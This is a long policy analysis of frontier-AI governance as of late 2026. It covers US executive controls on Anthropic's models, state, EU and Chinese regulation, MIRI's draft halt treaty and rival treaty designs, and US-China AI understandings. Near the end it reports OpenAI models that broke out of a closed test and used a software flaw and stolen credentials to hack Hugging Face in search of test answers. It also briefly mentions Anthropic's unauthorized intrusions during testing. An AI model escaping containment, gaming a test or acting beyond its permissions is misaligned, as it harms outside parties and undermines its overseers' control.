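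The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal safety teams, hire the outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because auditors need a standard to audit against and the companies may hire them a month before the minimum standards exist.

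The accord is a voluntary version of the audit step on the scale from disclosure to licensing. An auditor who found serious problems could report them to the board but could not stop a release.

### Is it really licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. The administration set the standards, chose who got early access, and decided when the public could have a model. Conner, who wrote both this analysis and the list of open questions, says that experts across the political spectrum also describe this as a licensing regime.

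The administration says that participation is voluntary and that its own order disclaims any licensing requirement. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the handling of Anthropic's models as a way to protect security while keeping America ahead in AI. The administration may well be right about the framework, since nobody outside can see how it works in practice. But the export controls were never voluntary. While they lasted, anyone who wanted to give a foreigner access needed an actual license. Lutnick ended them with a letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed export licenses, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It is therefore fair to call what happened in June and July de facto licensing, though there is less public evidence that it has continued since.

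The system lacks several things a licensing law would normally provide. It has no published criteria, and the tests for covered models are classified. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what officials fear most, but those reasons don't justify hiding who has to take the test or how long the review lasts.

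The controls also lack deadlines. The June order's 30-day limit applies only to the voluntary access period before trusted partners receive a model. It did not limit how long OpenAI had to keep its preview small, and the Commerce Department had no deadline for reconsidering the export controls.

An appeal would also be difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind such controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. But a developer planning to release another model in a few months has a strong reason not to sue the officials who might review that model.

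In its June statement, Anthropic asked that any power to block models follow a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Center for American Progress similarly proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### The danger of executive discretion

Whether or not Fable was dangerous, this kind of discretion lets officials reward friends and punish critics, because they can decide in secret and without stated criteria. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner just before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or demand changes to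 a model's political answers as a condition of release.

These cases are hypothetical, but the suspicion has a basis. When Commerce sent its letter, Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over safeguards on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

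The evidence that the export controls were retaliation is weaker. They lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI also faced a delay, even though it had signed a Pentagon contract. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use while OpenAI only had to postpone a launch, but that may be because Anthropic's model was already public and OpenAI's was not. If the government had published its reasons, they would have settled whether the controls were retaliation.

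### Three systems with written rules

The American states, the EU and China regulate developers through rules that anyone can read.

| System | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | In California and New York, training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties for developers that have over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents; Illinois adds outside audits | Mainly state attorneys general | No publicly known fines; New York's law takes effect in January 2027 |
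| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it | The Commission, through its AI Office | Power to fine since August 2026; no publicly known fines |
| China's filing system | Offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Cyberspace Administration of China | Refusal to list services, suspensions and removals |

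California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. A large developer writes its own safety plan, but once it publishes the plan, it is legally required to follow it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI denied this, saying the plan required them only in certain circumstances. The dispute shows a weakness of the California approach, since a company that writes its own rules can write them loosely. The approach can also discourage companies from promising much.

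New York's RAISE Act covers the same developers and will give them 72 hours to report most serious incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

Supporters see these laws as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It adds that California still needs better evaluation, fuller incident reports and a way to address recursive self-improvement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, also favors mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

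The laws' future is uncertain. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws will remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The federal bills described earlier would partly override them.

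**The European Union.** The EU's lower threshold covers many models that California's law does not. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's data in May 2026 included about fifteen models between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's of 10²⁶. Developers of models above the EU threshold must notify the Commission but do not need its permission to release them. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply and calls for outside evaluation, unless a similar model has already proved safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator.

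Most of these duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. This last power resembles revoking a license, except that the developer can sell its model until the Commission acts. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so there has been little time to see how well the law works.

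China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the regulator. Although this is legally a filing rather than a license, officials test the service and can decline to list it. A company that launches an unlisted service risks suspension.

The technical standard behind the assessment is unusually specific. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values," including challenges to the political system. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, but it was not written mainly to detect dangerous abilities such as finding software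 vulnerabilities.

China's regulator had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. In June 2025 it reported that a campaign against AI misuse, which targeted unregistered services among other things, had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. This is far more enforcement than under any Western system. But the rules only cover services offered to the public, so a Chinese developer needs approval to release even a harmless chatbot but could train a dangerous model for internal use without filing anything.

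### What the record can and cannot show

Borrowed powers were by far the fastest. Anthropic cut off its customers within a day of the Commerce Department's letter, whereas the EU took more than five years to get from the first draft of its AI Act to the power to fine a frontier developer. Such speed is valuable in an emergency, but it depended on Anthropic having kept the models' weights private.

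Anthropic would not necessarily have fared better under a statutory process. Its models were unavailable for 18 days, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last up to 45. But the bill would add a stated reason, a hearing and an expiry date for the order. Those protections matter most when the government is wrong. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that ordinary lawsuits are too slow to replace them, because a short restriction can end long before a court rules on it.

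China shows the limits of written rules, because its criteria are public and detailed but include political censorship. Publishing the American framework would let companies and voters see what the government demands, but the legitimacy of those demands would depend on what Congress allows officials to consider and whether courts can enforce those limits.

There is little evidence on whether these controls have improved safety. Nobody has shown that the controls on Fable prevented an attack, and the lack of a known disaster in those 18 days doesn't show that they did, since most days pass without one. To judge whether the intervention helped, outsiders would need to know what the jailbreak could do, what Anthropic changed, and whether the same attack failed afterwards. The state and EU laws produce more public information, but they are too new for anyone to compare accident rates before and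 after.

A stricter check at release would probably not have stopped Anthropic's four unauthorized intrusions, which began in the company's own tests.

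## What would an international agreement require of states?

An international agreement on frontier AI would require governments to restrict companies and laboratories on their own territory, and to let rivals check that they had done so. The main proposals differ in how much they would restrict. One would stop the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. Others would let development continue under shared supervision, or inside a project led by allied governments.

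The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, each with historical precedents and most with a commentary. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would halt the development of more capable AI until stated conditions are met.

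The case for a halt depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people want. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve it before they build superintelligence, and that regulators don't know how to solve it either. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify stopping. They acknowledge that under a halt people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Anyone who thinks the risk is far lower, or expects developers to solve alignment as they go, will think a halt isn't worth these losses.

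### The limits on training and chips

The draft sets four numerical limits.

| Limit | What it does | Why MIRI chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans any larger training run | It is slightly below the compute of near-frontier models from August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger amounts of further training on models that already exist | Nobody can recall published models, but states can prevent major upgrades to them |
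| 10²² FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring for larger runs | Hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of this size have seemed harmless |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Requires owners to keep any larger group of chips in a declared, monitored facility | Few individuals own so many, and a smaller cluster would take years to complete a banned run |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of chip capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and xAI's Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times the limit. Larkspur, the hypothetical start-up from the licensing example, could not train its model at all. Between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, and people could keep using them.

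For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would require an unusually strict license. The developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. An American university planning a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP would need a Chinese inspector's consent, unless the work fell under an exemption, such as one for medical technology or self-driving cars.

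The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could secretly complete a medium-sized run but would struggle to finish a forbidden one.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners would keep their property and could continue running existing models. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

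The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to easily find data centers with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000, but they say clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. They mention a slower schedule that would start with the largest sites, though it would give states more time to hide the rest.

Letting countries keep their chips also shortens breakout time, the time a state would need after abandoning an agreement to build the system the agreement was meant to prevent. If governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI's draft lets countries keep both because existing AI is useful and because MIRI thinks monitoring can work.

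The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than controlling training.

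### Can a treaty define forbidden research?

Limits on compute weaken as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as much after three years. To stay equally strict, the draft treaty would have to lower its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²², and its limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to less than one. Before long, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

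Progress can also come in jumps. The same research credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. So the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Less dangerous "controlled" research could continue under monitoring.

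Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, would remain permitted as long as it did not advance general abilities. That condition is very hard to apply before the research is done. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, which looked like a specific application. An official reviewing the project would have had little reason to stop it.

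The draft relies on a Research Controls division to settle such cases. The division would answer researchers' questions, revise the categories, and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American nuclear law provides a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated certain information about weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen, and officials decide which information qualifies. But the courts have never settled whether this violates the US Constitution's protection of speech. The government dropped the best-known case, against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

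A research ban therefore seems possible to administer but not to define precisely in advance. It would probably work best against large, well-funded projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. A handful of researchers pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Even an imperfect ban could slow such groups by depriving them of published results, funding and colleagues.

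### Would two governments be a legitimate authority?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

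Other countries would have little say. They could recommend amendments, but the agreement of the council's members would be enough for an amendment to take effect. France could be bound by a rule it had opposed, and it would lose its large AI clusters if it left. MIRI's draft compares the council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that board seats 35 countries.

The practical case for a small council is that AI changes quickly and no agreement can work without the two leading powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

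But some excluded countries have considerable bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the main processors for AI. If their governments refused to cooperate, nobody could track new chips reliably. The council would probably have to admit more members.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because most countries do not recognize it as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Admitting Chinese inspectors to TSMC's factories would be much more sensitive.

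For smaller countries, the main reason to join is access to chips. Only members could own large AI clusters, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Members would also need authorization to sell non-members ordinary chips made with 28-nanometer or newer technology, including the processors in most phones. This incentive is powerful, but a country that joined because of it might feel coerced.

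The two superpowers would need a different reason to agree, since they would be giving up the most. Scher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would give its owner no advantage because it would kill them too. If leaders believed this, each would want to stop regardless of what the other did. But a leader who expected to control a superintelligence would see it as an enormous prize and have a strong reason to cheat. MIRI judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

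### Leaving the agreement and ending the halt

A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording common in arms control agreements. Unusually, during those 12 months it would have to send its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council controls, or disable them permanently. Other members could still act against it after it left, using force as a last resort.

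It is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its data centers if it were leaving the agreement to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list stronger arrangements that states could set up beforehand. The United States and China could install switches that let each country shut down the other's clusters, or governments could require chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission. These arrangements would be more effective because they do not depend on the departing country's cooperation, but each side would have to give a rival power over its economy from the start.

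The paper suggests four conditions for ending the halt: several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts on methods that work for superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty's articles include neither these conditions nor an expiry date, so the limits would stay until the council changed them. Either superpower could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely, and the two together could end it before any of the conditions were met.

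### Continuing under supervision

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let a developer exceed the treaty's compute threshold after passing three kinds of audit. The first would examine the model for dangerous abilities, the second would check whether the developer could protect the model from theft, and the third would look at how the developer manages risk, including whether its staff treat safety as a priority. The IAEA already interviews workers at nuclear sites to assess whether they prioritize safety.

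Each government institute overseeing these audits may get full access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its findings. China would need to trust CAISI's assessment of an OpenAI model, and the United States would need to trust a Chinese assessment of a DeepSeek model. MIRI's draft avoids this by having inspectors from both countries take part, which provides more assurance but exposes more secrets.

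The treaty would also have to specify what an audit must prove, and Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about this. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers prove that a model is safe, though they admit that nobody can yet explain how these systems reach their conclusions. Requiring that proof might in effect halt AI development, while requiring only that tests find no clear danger might let almost every model pass.

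Martin and Kelly (2026) also favor constraining development over trusting developers. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, they argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such constraints would give negotiators more options than a single compute limit, but they would not settle the dispute over proof, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran every required test without knowing whether the tests were good enough.

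Because a supervised system does not restrict research, its threshold would have to keep falling. Miotti and Wasil propose an annual meeting in Geneva to revise theirs, while other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Mistakes would do less harm than under a halt. If the threshold were too low, a harmless project would face an unnecessary audit, whereas MIRI's treaty would forbid the project.

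Some designs combine supervision with a ban. Tolga Bilge, who also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Access in return for restraint

Belfield relies more on rewards. He proposes four institutions, starting with the domestic rules described earlier. An International AI Agency would harmonize those rules across countries, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Combining promotion with oversight is easier to justify in an international agency than in a national regulator, because a country with no frontier developers has little to gain from inspections alone.

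A Secure Chips Agreement would then give countries a reason to cooperate, because its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Only five governments would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would affect fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the world's chips. Buyers could not avoid its restrictions for long by stockpiling, since chips become outdated within a few years.

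Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, at least at first, because of espionage fears and its anger over US export controls. He points out that those controls already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would offer a way to regain access. That offer loses value as China's own chip industry grows, and smuggling weakens it too. In September 2024, Belfield called diversion relatively small, but MIRI later estimated that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even the low figure is almost three times what Larkspur would need for its training run.

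The agreement could also seem unfair. Critics have long said that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets some countries have a dangerous technology and denies it to others. Belfield expects similar complaints from large chip buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He answers that any country can qualify by adopting the standards, although a few chip-producing countries would have the most influence over them.

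The last institution he proposes is a joint project in which the United States, its democratic allies and private companies would train frontier models together. He models it on the program that built the F-35 fighter, with allies contributing money and expertise in return for limited access. The main computing clusters would be in the United States. Members would use the models remotely, or licensed organizations in each country could hold secure copies. If a pilot went well, the project would absorb the remaining private and national efforts, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it.

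Belfield compares an allied project with a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. The legitimacy ranking needs some caution because he bases it on the participation of several democracies, and most of the world would still be outside the project. He also expects the allies to have unequal power, with the United States making the decisions and consulting the others, who could object or withdraw.

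Allies would give up independent projects for a promise of access, and events since he wrote have made that promise look less reliable. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made no exception for allies. An ally would now probably want its own copy of the models, or a binding guarantee of access, before giving anything up.

The project would also do little to satisfy people who want a halt, because it would keep training larger models, up to and including AI that matches humans in all areas. Belfield argues that a clear lead would give the project time for safety work. MIRI would reply that more time helps only if someone knows how to use it before the system becomes dangerous.

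| Design | What it forbids | Who must join | Who decides | What members gain | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt drafted by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, larger undeclared clusters and research toward superintelligence | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | The United States and China, by consensus | Monitored use of AI chips, and assurance that rivals have stopped | Both powers agree to lift the limits; a state that leaves gives up its clusters |
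| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a threshold without rigorous oversight | In practice, countries with frontier developers | A network of safety institutes | Continued development, with rivals under the same rules | No set end; a pause would end once the risk was acceptable |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Large sales of advanced chips to countries that do not comply | Five chip-producing countries | The agency assesses; exporters withhold chips | Advanced chips and shared benefits | No set end; excluded countries can qualify later |
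| Belfield's allied project | Nothing at first; outside projects might later lose access to chips | The United States, allies and leading companies | Mainly the US government | Access to models and shared costs | Partners can withdraw; rivals might later reach agreements with the project |

### How negotiations could begin

MIRI does not expect states to accept its treaty all at once. An appendix describes one possible path in six stages, which its authors call hypothetical:

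1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure communication channels. Each government confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems once a year and gives notice of major training runs.
3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and other countries begin to make commitments.
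4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence using the solutions it has found.

The early stages could appeal to people who oppose a halt. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants to sustain American leadership in AI, recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the web version of MIRI's treaty, also accepts that governments might prefer smaller steps that keep a later shutdown possible.

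The hardest step is moving from notification to limits, because governments would then have to give up capabilities as well as information. A treaty reached gradually would also need to be stricter than the one MIRI drafted in 2025, because companies train stronger models and chips spread to more places while the two countries build confidence.

Governments usually agree on an aim first and work out the details during the talks, when they also learn what the other side will accept. They could therefore start negotiating an AI treaty before experts have settled exactly what it would ban, though some people disagree. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to prevent the production of nuclear weapons but disagreed about how. Over the following decades, they and other countries negotiated separate treaties on testing, proliferation and missiles. By contrast, governments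 called for the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement in 2021 without a shared idea of what it should achieve, and it contains few firm commitments.

By this standard, the lack of a shared aim is a bigger problem for an AI treaty than the lack of details. MIRI describes its numbers as best guesses, and negotiators could change them. Negotiators can agree on a threshold, but they still need some technical groundwork that bargaining can't produce, such as a method for detecting secret research.

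The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 show what can happen without such a method. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, each side's decision about how many inspections to accept was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could tolerate. The two sides could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by limiting large training runs but not research. However, continued research would weaken a compute limit every year, whereas underground testing did not weaken the ban on atmospheric tests.

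## What have governments and companies agreed so far?

By December 2026, no two governments had agreed to limit how large or capable an AI model may become. Governments had signed several declarations and one treaty, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Some leading companies had gone further in one respect by saying they would accept a slower pace if their rivals did too. That offer depends on being able to check whether rivals have slowed down, and nobody has built a way to do this.

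### Declarations, a treaty and a UN forum

| Agreement | Who joined | Legally binding? | Does it limit frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | No, but ministers promised to work out which risks would be too severe |
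| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and United Kingdom declined | No | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organizations, including the United States and China | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Signers include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China | Yes, for those that ratify it | No |
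| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created in August 2025 | Open to all UN members | No | No |
| US-China AI Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | No | No |

The summit declarations gained more signers as they focused less on catastrophic risk. The Bletchley declaration was largely about the dangers the most capable models might pose, while the New Delhi declaration was mainly about spreading access to AI and its economic benefits.

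The Seoul summit came closest to setting a limit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised there to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper this is a stronger promise than any government has made, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models exceed it.

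The Council of Europe convention is binding, but a country could ratify it, comply with it fully and still let a company train a model of any size. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with those rights.

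The UN forum is an annual meeting where governments and others exchange views, supported by a scientific panel of 40 experts. Neither can make rules, and the General Assembly restricted both to non-military AI. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could still help by giving American and Chinese officials a common account of the evidence, though American officials will find it harder to rely on a body their government opposed.

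### Washington and Beijing in September

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first summit, in May, they agreed that their governments would start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first such talks under Trump. The Biden administration held one round in Geneva in 2024.

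The September summit in Washington produced a short text, which the Chinese and US governments published in nearly the same words. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), AI is seventh on a list of eight. The two sides agreed on an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange in November, and on a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents." The White House version, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), gives the timing of the next exchange as "by" November.

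The published wording does not define an incident or require either government to report one. The channel could still matter a great deal in an emergency. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test and hacked outside companies without anyone telling them to. If an American model hacked a Chinese bank without instructions, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent them from retaliating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

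Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, but nobody presented it as a limit on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments," and Trump as saying of AI regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is."

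### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

The record of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, is much less clear. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure it "always remains under human control." It does not report that Trump agreed, and it does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel from September.

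At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The news site BigGo Finance reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Both reports can be true, since a president can reject global regulation and still want an understanding with his main rival. Neither government has published a list of these guardrails.

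The most specific claim came a day later from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the other two might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) adds that no written statement released after the talks included it.

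The September summit is a reason to be cautious about spoken accounts like this one. According to CBS News, the White House said then that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but China's list of outcomes, published the next day, uses the term AI throughout.

An earlier and firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. Bessent's version would cover far more kinds of military action, but there is less in writing to hold either government to. Neither understanding restricts what a company or an army may build.

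Trade in chips continued separately. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, was still the best that China could buy with a license, and that Chinese orders had been scarce because China was trying to build its own supply. He also argued that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An administration that thinks this way gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, but would have to give up the lead it is counting on if it agreed to limit development.

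### Companies offer to slow down together

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the call in *When AI builds itself*, which they wrote for Anthropic's research institute. They reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, and warned that a system able to build its own successors might arrive sooner than most institutions expect.

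Their offer depends on having systems to check that developers around the world had really slowed or stopped, and on the other developers at or near the frontier doing so verifiably. If both conditions were met, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause." This predicts Anthropic's behavior but does not commit the company to it. Favaro and Clark also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but they did not propose answers. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubted that the offer was a genuine call to slow down and thought that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

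Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would do best by racing ahead even if all the others slowed, so an agreement would collapse without penalties. If Anthropic means what it wrote, its situation is different, because it would rather slow down than race as long as the others slow down too. Then the main obstacle is trust, and good monitoring could be nearly enough to sustain an agreement. But Favaro and Clark also warn that whoever continues in secret could take the lead, and some companies may find that too tempting. Nobody knows which description fits all the leading developers, and one company that prefers to race could be enough to break an agreement.

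OpenAI took a different position that week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group." OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet from a closed test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause training for a time. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts believed the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the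 company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. The Seoul commitments were written for such cases, but the public still had to rely on the company's own judgment.

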